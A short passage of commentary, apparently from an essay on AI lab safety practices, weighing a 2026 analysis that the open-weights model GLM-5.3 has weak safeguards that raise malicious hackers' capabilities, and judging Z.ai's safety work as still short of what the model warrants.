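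Better procedures also didn't guarantee a well-protected model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, although defenders benefit too. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. If they are right, Z.ai now does more of the safety work that is possible with an open release, but still less than a model as capable as GLM-5.3 warrants.
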